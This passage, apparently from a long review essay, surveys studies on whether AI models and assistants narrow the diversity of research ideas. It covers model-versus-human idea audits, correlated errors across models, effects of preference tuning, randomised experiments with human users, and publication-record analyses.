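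In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) based their main result on classifying ideas rather than on embeddings. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified a few earlier papers that could have inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, and had each model propose an idea. In a separate run, GPT-5.4-mini classified every human and AI idea by research gap and by method, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed well with those of two human checkers.

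The human papers were spread almost evenly over the categories. The entropies that Chen and colleagues report convert to an effective number of 6.1 kinds of gap for the human papers and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models. For kinds of method, the effective number was 6.0 for the human papers and between 4.1 and 5.5 for the models. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the claim that two bodies of work were disconnected, compared with 12% of the human ones. People more often replaced one faulty component of an existing method or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had confused.

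This is the clearest sign of a narrower range in any of the comparisons with published papers, though the task encourages some of the narrowing. A model given several papers and asked to find the gaps between them will naturally propose combining them. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and the preference remained, but every version still began with a few papers, whereas a scientist may begin with a failed experiment.

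*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared raw AI ideas for products with raw human ones. Customers were more willing to buy the products AI proposed, and an AI idea was seven times as likely as a human one to rank in the top 10%. But the AI ideas were less varied on several measures, though the difference ranged from small to very large. So publication can't account for the whole gap, at least for consumer products.

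*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found that people have good ideas that AI systems miss, so people's wider range isn't just the result of having more bad ideas. The same gaps appeared across 66 models and persisted when people worked with AI.

### What 6,749 scientists judged

Honglin Bao, James Evans and colleagues asked the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate AI hypotheses based on their own work. Most of the preprints were in biology and medicine, and the rest were in chemistry and the social sciences. The results, released in June 2026, include 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. For each preprint, a model first extracted the scientific puzzle and its background, and a filter removed passages that revealed the scientists' own hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from what remained. Nineteen were ordinary chat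 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, five were reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, and two were agents that could carry out long research tasks. Newer models have since superseded nearly all 26.

The scientists' ratings can't show how varied the ideas were, because each scientist saw five hypotheses picked to differ from one another. Bao and Evans measured breadth from the text alone. They calculated the embedding similarity of hypotheses about the same paper. They also plotted each hypothesis as a move away from the starting puzzle, compressed the plot to two or three dimensions, and measured how far each group of models' hypotheses spread out.

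The reasoning models spread more widely than the chat models on both measures, which is the result people usually quote from this study. On the plots, however, the difference between reasoning models and human authors was too uncertain to show whether the models were narrower. The compressed plots are also not very reliable for measuring spread, because the technique behind them preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances.

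Every model proposed null hypotheses, such as that a drug has no effect, clearly less often than the human authors did. The human hypotheses came from published papers, which rarely report null results, so scientists probably consider null hypotheses even more often in private. Evans and Bao suggest that models rarely propose them because journals rarely published any for the models to learn from.

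Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding about reasoning. When they switched on a step-by-step thinking mode in two models, the ideas became more alike. The effective number of kinds of gap fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in Qwen3-8B and from 3.8 to 3.3 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than comparing o3 with GPT-4o, which differ in many other ways, but it covers only two models, one of them very small. Both results could be right, because they use different measures. Reasoning might spread hypotheses over more specific subjects, which would increase the distance between embeddings, while the model keeps using the same general recipe.

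### Different companies, similar answers

Using several models can keep a field's ideas from narrowing only if the models differ from one another. The best-known evidence that they don't comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The main analysis covers 25 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Qwen. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe an iPhone case.

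These numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem, because even different ideas in answer to the same request score about 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues, who established that baseline, also re-examined the paper's most famous example, in which metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. Jiang and colleagues shared answers from 43 of the models with them. Of these answers, 90% used the river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used various other images, each of them rare. Time also drew some of the least varied answers among the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried themselves.

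Part of the effect remains, because pairs of answers in the original data passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. So the models do repeat themselves and one another, but nobody has shown that they do it more than people would. The long tail also means that the models contain rarer ideas, which a different request can bring out.

Studies of models' mistakes avoid having to decide what counts as the same idea. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company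 agreed slightly more. More accurate models were also more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when different companies had built them.

That last finding suggests that combining the best models would add less variety than one might hope. The comparison with chance is weaker evidence, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong answer, and people who get the question wrong presumably pick that one too. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

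*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a different weakness. It found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, but errors on such questions can correlate strongly even when forecasters think independently. If two forecasters know nothing and make independent guesses scattered around 50%, both will be too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't.

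*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines a related problem, shared errors, by testing 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Models can share errors on such questions simply because they all misjudge very large or very small quantities. After removing that trend and using measures that resist outliers, the study found that the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Before that correction, single answers from different models correlated at 0.591, a level at which thirty answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. The study did not detect greater similarity among models from the same family than among models from different families, and Bao and Evans likewise found no sign that models from one company produced especially similar hypotheses.

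### Why the answers cluster

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This step alone needn't make their ideas average or less varied. A model that learned the frequencies in that text perfectly and sampled from them faithfully would be as varied as the people who wrote the text. For example, it would compare time to a river exactly as often as they did.

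Models learn rare patterns less well than common ones because they have seen fewer examples. Systems also often exclude unlikely words when sampling. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, let their models choose only among the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely words, and raising it restores some variety but also causes more errors.

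Companies then tune their models on human preferences. People, or a program trained on their judgments, compare pairs of answers. The training makes the preferred kind more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. In the ideal case, this multiplies each answer's probability by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where *r* is how highly the raters value the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose five ideas start out equally likely and raters value one of them more than the rest by 2β. Its share rises from 20% to 65%, and the effective number of ideas falls from 5 to 3.1. Even a slight preference can have this effect if β is small.

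Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested the effect of preference tuning on its own. They used open models available in versions from before and after the tuning, and asked copies of each version questions with one right and one wrong answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the correlation between the copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 with tuning. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75, and accuracy improved by ten percentage points. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may inflate all the correlations, and right-or-wrong questions provide only indirect evidence about research ideas.

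Preference tuning can't be the whole explanation. Copies of a Llama model without preference tuning still made errors that correlated at 0.36. The errors of tuned models from four different families correlated at 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies of the same model. Begin and colleagues attribute the overlap between families to shared knowledge. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and Jiang and colleagues add that models may also have learned from text that other models wrote. Neither group could check this for commercial models, because the companies don't disclose their training data.

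The remaining cause lies outside the model. People who think for themselves start from different training, memories and interests, but when a hundred people ask one system an identical question, their answers all come from a single distribution. An audit that sends the same prompt thousands of times excludes these differences by design.

### Giving each agent a different topic

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the starting point matters. In this benchmark, AI agents searched a collection of papers ending in December 2025 and wrote research proposals. The researchers compared these with what people in the same four areas of computer science published between January and August 2026. They tested six models: Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon. Together, the models wrote more than 90,000 proposals,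 mostly in groups of 300.

Some agents were told only which area they worked in, while others were also given a topic. More common topics were assigned more often. A judge model broke each proposal into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and checked which of these parts it shared with the most similar proposals in its group. The diversity score is 100 minus the weighted percentage of parts shared.

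| Area | Human papers | Qwen3.8, area only | Qwen3.8, with topics | K2 Horizon, area only | K2 Horizon, with topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning systems | 85 | 32 | 74 | 49 | 83 |
| Code generation | 87 | 46 | 67 | 61 | 77 |
| World models | 84 | 37 | 66 | 66 | 80 |
| Automated research | 88 | 18 | 59 | 38 | 80 |

Without topics, the agents' proposals were far less varied than the human papers. With topics, K2 Horizon's proposals came close to the human level in three of the four areas. No group of proposals from any model quite reached that level, and the real gap is probably somewhat wider, because the human collections contained between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, and a paper in a larger collection is more likely to closely resemble another.

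AI proposals also covered fewer tasks than human papers in a count by Zhong and colleagues. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers, and labelled the task and method in each. The human papers covered 200 different tasks. The proposals covered 36 when agents knew only the area, 125 when they had topics, and 192 when they had topics and could also read the proposals that others had written in earlier rounds.

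Records of ChatGPT use show that most scientists bring their own question to an assistant, so they resemble the agents with topics more than those without. The risk of narrowing would then be greater for people who ask an assistant what to work on, and for automated researchers given only a broad goal.

The benchmark's main result is about how closely the AI proposals match what people went on to do. Zhong and colleagues scored the human papers against one another to see how much overlap is normal. The AI proposals' overlap with the human papers was about 26% of that level for cited works and 18% for ideas. The proposals often shared a problem with a human paper but almost never an approach or a research plan. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas apply new methods to existing questions. Making the groups up to 17 times larger barely improved the match.

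An AI that proposed only excellent ideas that no human had thought of would score zero on matching, so a low score doesn't show that an AI's range is narrow. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven experienced reviewers to assess 192 papers and proposals without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the chance of success at 71 for the human papers, 54 for proposals that matched a human paper and 47 for those that matched none. They also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI work, so the blinding was far from perfect. The human researchers had already done their studies, so they could leave out whatever had failed. The reviews are still decent evidence that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

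The results may not hold for larger models, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are the small, cheap members of their families. But newer models did no better at matching. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, and the four trained later reached 14%, even though the later ones might have seen some of the human papers.

### Famous papers and famous cases

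IdeaTaste also covers the sources that agents cite. In the area of machine-learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.7 on a measure of citation diversity when its agents were given only the area and 33.9 when they were also given topics, compared with 13.5 for the human papers. The measure rewards groups whose members cite different works, and a group of 300 has fewer chances to repeat citations than a field with 5,188 papers, so the AI's higher score with topics may be partly due to its smaller group. Still, agents with a topic and a search tool evidently don't all have to cite the same few papers.

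AI tools may also favour papers that are already famous. Andres Algaba and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing references from machine-learning papers and asking GPT-4 to supply them from memory. The real papers it suggested tended to have more citations than the original references, and differences in age or venue did not explain this. A model's training text mentions a much-cited paper many times, so the model is more likely to reproduce it. Tools that search a database depend less on memory, but they inherit the search's ranking. If that ranking favours citations, as Google Scholar's appears to, the assistant's suggestions will too, and users will never see the list it chose from.

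Models' recall of legal cases shows a similar pattern. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues tested four models from 2022 and 2023 on questions about randomly chosen federal cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on trial court cases, and on prominent cases than on obscure ones. Those models are obsolete, but the pattern suggests how an assistant could narrow the range of cases a lawyer considers. A lawyer who learns that it is dependable only on leading cases may use it only for those, and one who doesn't check its answers may cite cases that don't exist.

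Legal research products reduce the problem by retrieving real documents before they answer. In a test published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues found false or misleading statements in about 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI and about 33% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The companies have since updated both products. The test measured accuracy, and a product could become more accurate while giving every lawyer the same three leading cases. To detect narrowing, researchers would have to repeat Mart's database comparison using AI products, and count how many different relevant cases the products return when lawyers describe the same problem in their own words.

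### A case where AI methods varied

The strongest evidence against a general narrowing comes from the June 2026 study in which AI agents analysed whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both far more capable models than most of those in the audits of ideas. Over 20 runs, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex produced 359, close to the number from 20 human teams. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched a human one.

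However, much of Claude Code's variety is within each run rather than between runs. An average run tried 53 specifications, and that average would be just as high if all 20 runs had tried the same 53. Some details suggest that the agents started out alike. Every run planned between 14 and 21 specifications, while the human teams' plans ranged from 4 to 21. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. A profession that relied only on Codex would have lost this standard method without anyone deciding to drop it. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs.

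The agents could also search the web, and the study of the 73 human teams was already public, so some of the agents' variety may have come from human work on the same question. Even so, the result is compatible with the narrower ideas found in the other audits. An analyst with a fixed question and dataset has known options, such as which countries to include or how to measure immigration, and a fast agent can work through them. There is no such list for choosing the question itself, and in that task the agents have so far depended heavily on the topic they were given.

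## Experiments in which people work with AI

People who use a model with a narrow range of ideas may still consider a wide range themselves, because they can ignore its suggestions or combine them with their own ideas. To measure AI's effect, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't, but the comparison can mislead if people choose for themselves whether to use it. Scientists who adopted AI early may already have been drawn to fashionable topics, and if so, their ideas would resemble one another with or without the tool. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. The groups then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a difference between them at the end comes from the tool or from luck.

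### Better stories, more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) report the best-known experiment of this kind in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults on a randomly assigned topic. About a third worked alone. The rest could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea to start from, some only once and others up to five times, and 88% of the people given this option used it. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had had help.

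Raters judged stories by writers with access to one AI idea to be 5.4% more novel than unaided stories. With access to five ideas, the difference was 8.1%. Raters also considered the assisted stories more suitable for their audience and more publishable. Writers who had done badly on a word test of creativity beforehand got most of the benefit, while the best performers gained almost nothing. Writers with access to AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than unaided writers rated theirs.

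Doshi and Hauser then measured how similar each story's embedding was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, each about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to the AI's suggestions than the unaided stories, which suggests that writers stuck to what they had been shown.

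Writers who could ask AI for five ideas wrote stories that were about as similar to one another as those of writers who could ask for only one. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower selection of stories. It is less clear how many distinct plots were lost, because the embeddings used to measure similarity also reflect phrasing.

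### Brainstorming with ChatGPT

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a much more dramatic result in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, a reanalysis of experiments that Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung had run for another purpose. Lee and Chung had asked people to think of gifts, toys and new uses for household objects, and had randomly assigned them to work with or without ChatGPT. Some of those without it could search the web. Each person submitted one idea, and judges rated the ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative on average. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, found the same benefit in the original data, ranging from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations across the six experiments.

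Meincke and colleagues found that in 37 of 45 comparisons, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse than those produced in other ways, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* In the most extreme case, a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100% in the group without AI. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

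The brick-and-fan toy isn't a typical example. All 45 comparisons come from the same few experiments, which mostly used GPT-3.5, a model that is long obsolete. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, and Meincke and colleagues suspect that its task left little room for variety to begin with.

Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own thoughts with web searches came up with the most unique concepts. A search engine is also a shared tool, and people with the same task presumably typed similar queries, so sharing a tool can't be the whole problem. The difference is probably that search users, like users of legal databases, still have to turn the results into an idea, whereas ChatGPT supplies one.

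### Two averages that disagree

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that AI makes people's work more alike, but their estimates of the effect's size differ. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, estimate that working with AI lowers diversity by 0.86 standard deviations. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and called the effect small. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and one AI-assisted piece and one unaided piece are picked at random, the AI-assisted piece would be more typical of its group than the unaided piece is of its own 73% of the time with an effect of 0.86 and 59% of the time with an effect of 0.33, where 50% would mean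 no effect.

The smaller estimate is more believable. Holzner and colleagues had only six results on diversity, from four studies, and in one of those studies nobody worked with AI. It compared stories by people with stories by 60 AI models. Including it matters most for their finding that diversity fell furthest, by 1.26 standard deviations, among participants with an academic background. That figure combines this study with only one other, an experiment in which 310 people recruited through universities wrote research proposals with or without GPT-4. The proposals are the closest thing in the meta-analysis to expert research, but we can't tell from the combined figure how GPT-4 affected their diversity.

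*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) also presents two findings as though both showed what happens when people use AI. Doshi and Hauser's result does show this. The other finding, that human essays add two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays do, compares human writing with AI writing.

According to Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, De Rooij and Biskjaer included only studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. Some of these studies compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common, so they lack random assignment, but they also showed a small loss of variety. The effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip, which are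 less like most research questions.

### When AI ideas made a group more varied

AI widened the range of ideas in one large experiment, reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 844 volunteers, many of them through a newsletter for creative professionals. Each volunteer looked at some example ideas for using an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe, ranked them and then added one. In the control group, the examples were the six most recent ideas from other people in that group. In the other groups, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label identifying them as AI-generated. Each new idea became an example for the next volunteers, in chains of 20 people.

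The groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas than the control group. The difference was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no difference. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. No group's ideas were more creative, according to an automated grader trained on human ratings.

Ashkinaze and colleagues could also track how the difference developed. In the control group, ideas became more alike as each chain went on. The typical distance between them fell by about 7 points over 20 people, on a scale where 100 would mean unrelated ideas. This decline disappeared in the condition with many AI examples. Each condition had 35 separate chains, so the researchers saw the process repeat many times. Doshi and Hauser had only one large group per condition, and each story's similarity score depended on the other stories in that group.

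The likely explanation is that people in the control group were copying one another, and the AI ideas interrupted this. An AI assistant can therefore narrow a field if its researchers would otherwise think independently, but broaden it if they would otherwise follow a famous colleague. Suppose that 60 of the 100 researchers in the invented field copy an approach they have seen, while the other 40 spread themselves evenly over all 20 approaches. If the 60 all copy one famous colleague, the effective number of approaches is about 6. If they copy an AI assistant that suggests five approaches equally often, it is about 13. If they also spread themselves evenly, it is 20.

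Doshi and Hauser compared people who used AI with people who had no outside source of ideas. Scientists rarely work in such isolation, because they read the same journals and hear the same talks. Experiments with isolated control groups therefore probably overstate how much variety a real field would lose by using AI.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' result may not apply to AI research assistants. Their volunteers saw AI ideas in passing, mixed with human ones, and spent an average of under two and a half minutes on each response, whereas someone who asks an assistant a question gets only the assistant's ideas. The task was also open-ended, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found less narrowing in open-ended tasks generally. Still, the result deserves more weight than it usually gets. Holzner and colleagues left the study out of their estimate for diversity, although it had nearly as many participants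 as the four studies they included combined.

### Prompts, timing and repetition

The choice of comparison group seems to matter most, but other design features could also change the result. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users. Most of what follows therefore comes from comparing different experiments, which is weaker evidence than varying one feature within a single experiment.

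The best-tested feature is whether everyone draws on the same prompt. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having ten different AI personas write 300 story plots for people to use. The resulting stories were as varied as those of unaided writers, and there were some signs of greater variety when each writer got a single plot. Much of the narrowing in the original experiment may therefore have come from giving every writer ideas generated from the same prompt. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found a similar effect for product ideas, which became most varied when people identified the needs and AI proposed the solutions.

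People could provide this variety themselves by asking different questions, but in the brainstorming experiments they often didn't. Meincke and colleagues attribute part of the convergence to participants who typed similar prompts. But everyone in those experiments had the same assignment, while experts start from different problems. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, a biography and a list of publications were enough to get most of the 24 researchers a direction of their own.

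The AI's effect could also depend on whether people see its ideas before having their own. Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask for an idea before they started writing. Someone who already has a plot in mind may be less influenced by the AI's ideas, and Meincke recommends that teams start with human ideas for this reason. None of the experiments described so far randomly varied the order. A registered experiment, *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, is designed to vary it for people judging ideas. Some participants assess a set of ideas before discussing it with a chatbot, and one of the outcomes is how far people's assessments converge.

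Repeated exposure to AI ideas can help or harm diversity. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' chains, the diversity advantage of seeing many AI ideas grew from one person to the next because the control group kept converging. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), students who used ChatGPT for creative tasks day after day produced increasingly similar work. The chains mixed AI ideas with human ones, whereas the students kept going back to ChatGPT.

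### After people stop using AI

*When ChatGPT is gone* is also the main evidence that people's ideas can remain more alike after they stop using AI. In the experiment, some of the 61 college students used ChatGPT and the others worked unaided. The ChatGPT users were more creative on each of the five days they had it. When they worked without it on the seventh day, and again after 30 days, their creativity was back to normal, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the students who had worked unaided.

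This would be a bad outcome, since the benefit disappeared and the harm remained. But 61 students are very few for measuring a property of whole groups. The students may also have picked up ChatGPT's format and phrasing rather than its ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of a lasting effect in the few studies that tested for one, but they call this evidence preliminary.

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, also ended their randomised experiments with a round in which nobody had help. They found that earlier AI assistance could leave people less creative on their own. Neither experiment shows what years of daily use would do to a scientist, who would also keep learning from failed experiments and from colleagues.

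### Trials in legal work

Randomised trials in law have mainly measured whether AI improves the quality or speed of people's work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had 60 law students complete realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a complaint or a contract, with or without GPT-4. Using GPT-4 made the students much faster and did so consistently, but graders who didn't know which work was done with it found only slight and inconsistent improvements in quality.

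In 2025, Schwarcz and another group of colleagues ran a follow-up study with 127 students and six tasks. Students worked with o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI; with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves real documents before it answers; or without AI. Both tools made students more productive on most tasks and improved the quality of their work. Students using o1-preview produced more invented material than students without AI, while those using Vincent AI produced about the same amount.

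The main results of both trials are about quality, speed and errors, which can't show whether the range of ideas narrowed. But trials like these could measure narrowing well, because many people work on the same problem. Researchers could list the authorities and arguments in each memo, then compare how much the memos overlap among students with AI and among students without it.

### From stories to expert work

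*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. AI mainly improved the quality of the ideas, while human judgment remained useful for choosing among them. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a mixture. This resembles the pattern in the invented field, since each person drew on a wider range of knowledge while the two professions became harder to tell apart. It doesn't establish that the company ended up with fewer distinct ideas, because a specialist who can combine both kinds of knowledge might find products that neither profession would have proposed.

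Experts may be harder to influence than the people in most of these experiments, because they know enough to reject bad suggestions. In Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis, AI made laypeople's work more creative by 0.65 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on the work of people from academia or business. People who gain little from an assistant's ideas may be adopting few of them, and if so, they would lose less variety.

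Expertise does not reliably protect people from being swayed by irrelevant or automated cues, however. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes several studies of experienced professionals. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced their choice. A manipulated asking price affected the valuations of experienced estate agents about as much as those of students. Among 50 professional readers of mammograms, the six most skilled got worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. These are quick judgments of a number or an image, whereas a scientist has months to discover that a hypothesis suggested by an assistant is poor. But she spends those months on the assistant's idea instead of one of her own.

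Scientists' standards for accepting an idea aren't fixed either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 57 researchers repeatedly rated the same research idea alongside ideas from AI, and their ratings of it drifted. This may have been ordinary inconsistency, since people often score the same thing differently when asked twice. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that when they labelled AI ideas as such, people borrowed from them more for objects that were harder to find uses for. They tested only five objects and call the finding speculative, but it may matter for experts, who spend much of their time on hard questions.

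The largest difference between these experiments and expert work may be that experts are rewarded for being first. Doshi and Hauser paid nothing extra for creativity, and a writer lost nothing if a stranger's story resembled hers. A scientist who has the same idea as a rival may lose the credit for it. As in Kitcher's model, this risk gives scientists a reason to pursue ideas that few others are working on and to be suspicious of whatever an assistant suggests first.

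Researchers have an incentive to publish an idea first, but someone who asks an assistant for a hypothesis can't see that others have received the same one until one of them publishes it. The incentive will therefore do more to remove duplicates from the published record than from the ideas people consider. A trial could test this by rewarding researchers for proposals nobody else made and giving an assistant to half the participants, chosen at random. Huang, Long and Pi (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, registered a randomised trial of AI in research writing that would measure innovativeness and how long the effects last. To detect narrowing, it would also have to compare the participants' ideas with one another.

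## What publication and grant records show about scientists who use AI

Experiments that last a few weeks can't show what happens when scientists use AI for years. Publication and grant records cover millions of papers and decades of work, but nobody randomly assigned the scientists in them to use AI.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that AI could lead to a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". In an interview with Scientific American, they described two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists move towards the questions that AI tools can answer, because the tools make them more productive on those questions. In a monoculture of the knower, AI replaces people whose different perspectives would have helped them spot different false assumptions. Messeri and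 Crockett argued that this could happen but did not measure it. Publication records can be used to test for the first monoculture fairly well, but they provide little evidence about the second.

### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is a large test of this kind. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI methods appear.

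To find papers that used AI, they trained a language model called BERT on the titles and abstracts of papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify all the others. Human experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, with three experts per paper. Against the experts' majority verdicts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every AI paper and mislabelled no others. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

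Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. (The University of Chicago news release *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* gives the citation figure as 4.85.) Among junior scientists who went on to lead a project, those who used AI did so after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't.

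Hao and colleagues found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers in the same discipline. They turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers, drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same discipline, and measured how far each group's most distant paper was from the group's average position. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median of this distance, which they called "knowledge extent", was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI papers also had lower entropy.

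The remaining headline figure is for engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite one another. This score was 22% lower when the earlier paper used AI. If ten papers cite an earlier one, for example, there are 45 possible citations among the ten, and four actual citations would give a score of about 9%.

This study is only indirect evidence about chat assistants. It mainly counts research that used AI as a method, in a period when that usually meant sorting images or finding patterns in data. Support vector machines and principal component analysis, both much older than ChatGPT, were among the most common methods. A biologist who asks a chatbot for hypotheses but doesn't mention it in her abstract counts as a non-user. The results for 2023 onwards point the same way, but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary.

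### What the percentages can and can't show

The 4.63% figure comes from comparing two groups of papers of equal size. It doesn't show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it would have without AI, although the paper's abstract describes AI adoption as shrinking that range. Topics would disappear only if AI papers replaced more varied ones. If scientists wrote their AI papers in addition to everything they would have written anyway, no topic would disappear, though attention would be less evenly spread.

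Papers that share any method will probably look somewhat alike, too. A set of 1,000 papers that use electron microscopes, for example, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than 1,000 papers chosen from everything else. BERT identified the AI papers from the wording of their titles and abstracts, and the embeddings came from the same text, so some of the gap may reflect shared vocabulary. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other method would show how much.

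The measure is also sensitive to outliers, because a single unusual paper sets the extent of a whole group. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the study that asked preprint authors to rate AI hypotheses, instead uses the average distance from the centre, which is less affected by outliers. But Hao and colleagues' entropy result doesn't depend on the most distant paper, and it agrees with the main finding.

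The drop in engagement is harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues think it shows "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. But they also found that papers citing an AI paper covered about 3.5% more ground than those citing other papers. A geologist and a cancer researcher who cite the same image-recognition paper have no reason to cite each other, so low engagement could simply mean that the method had spread widely.

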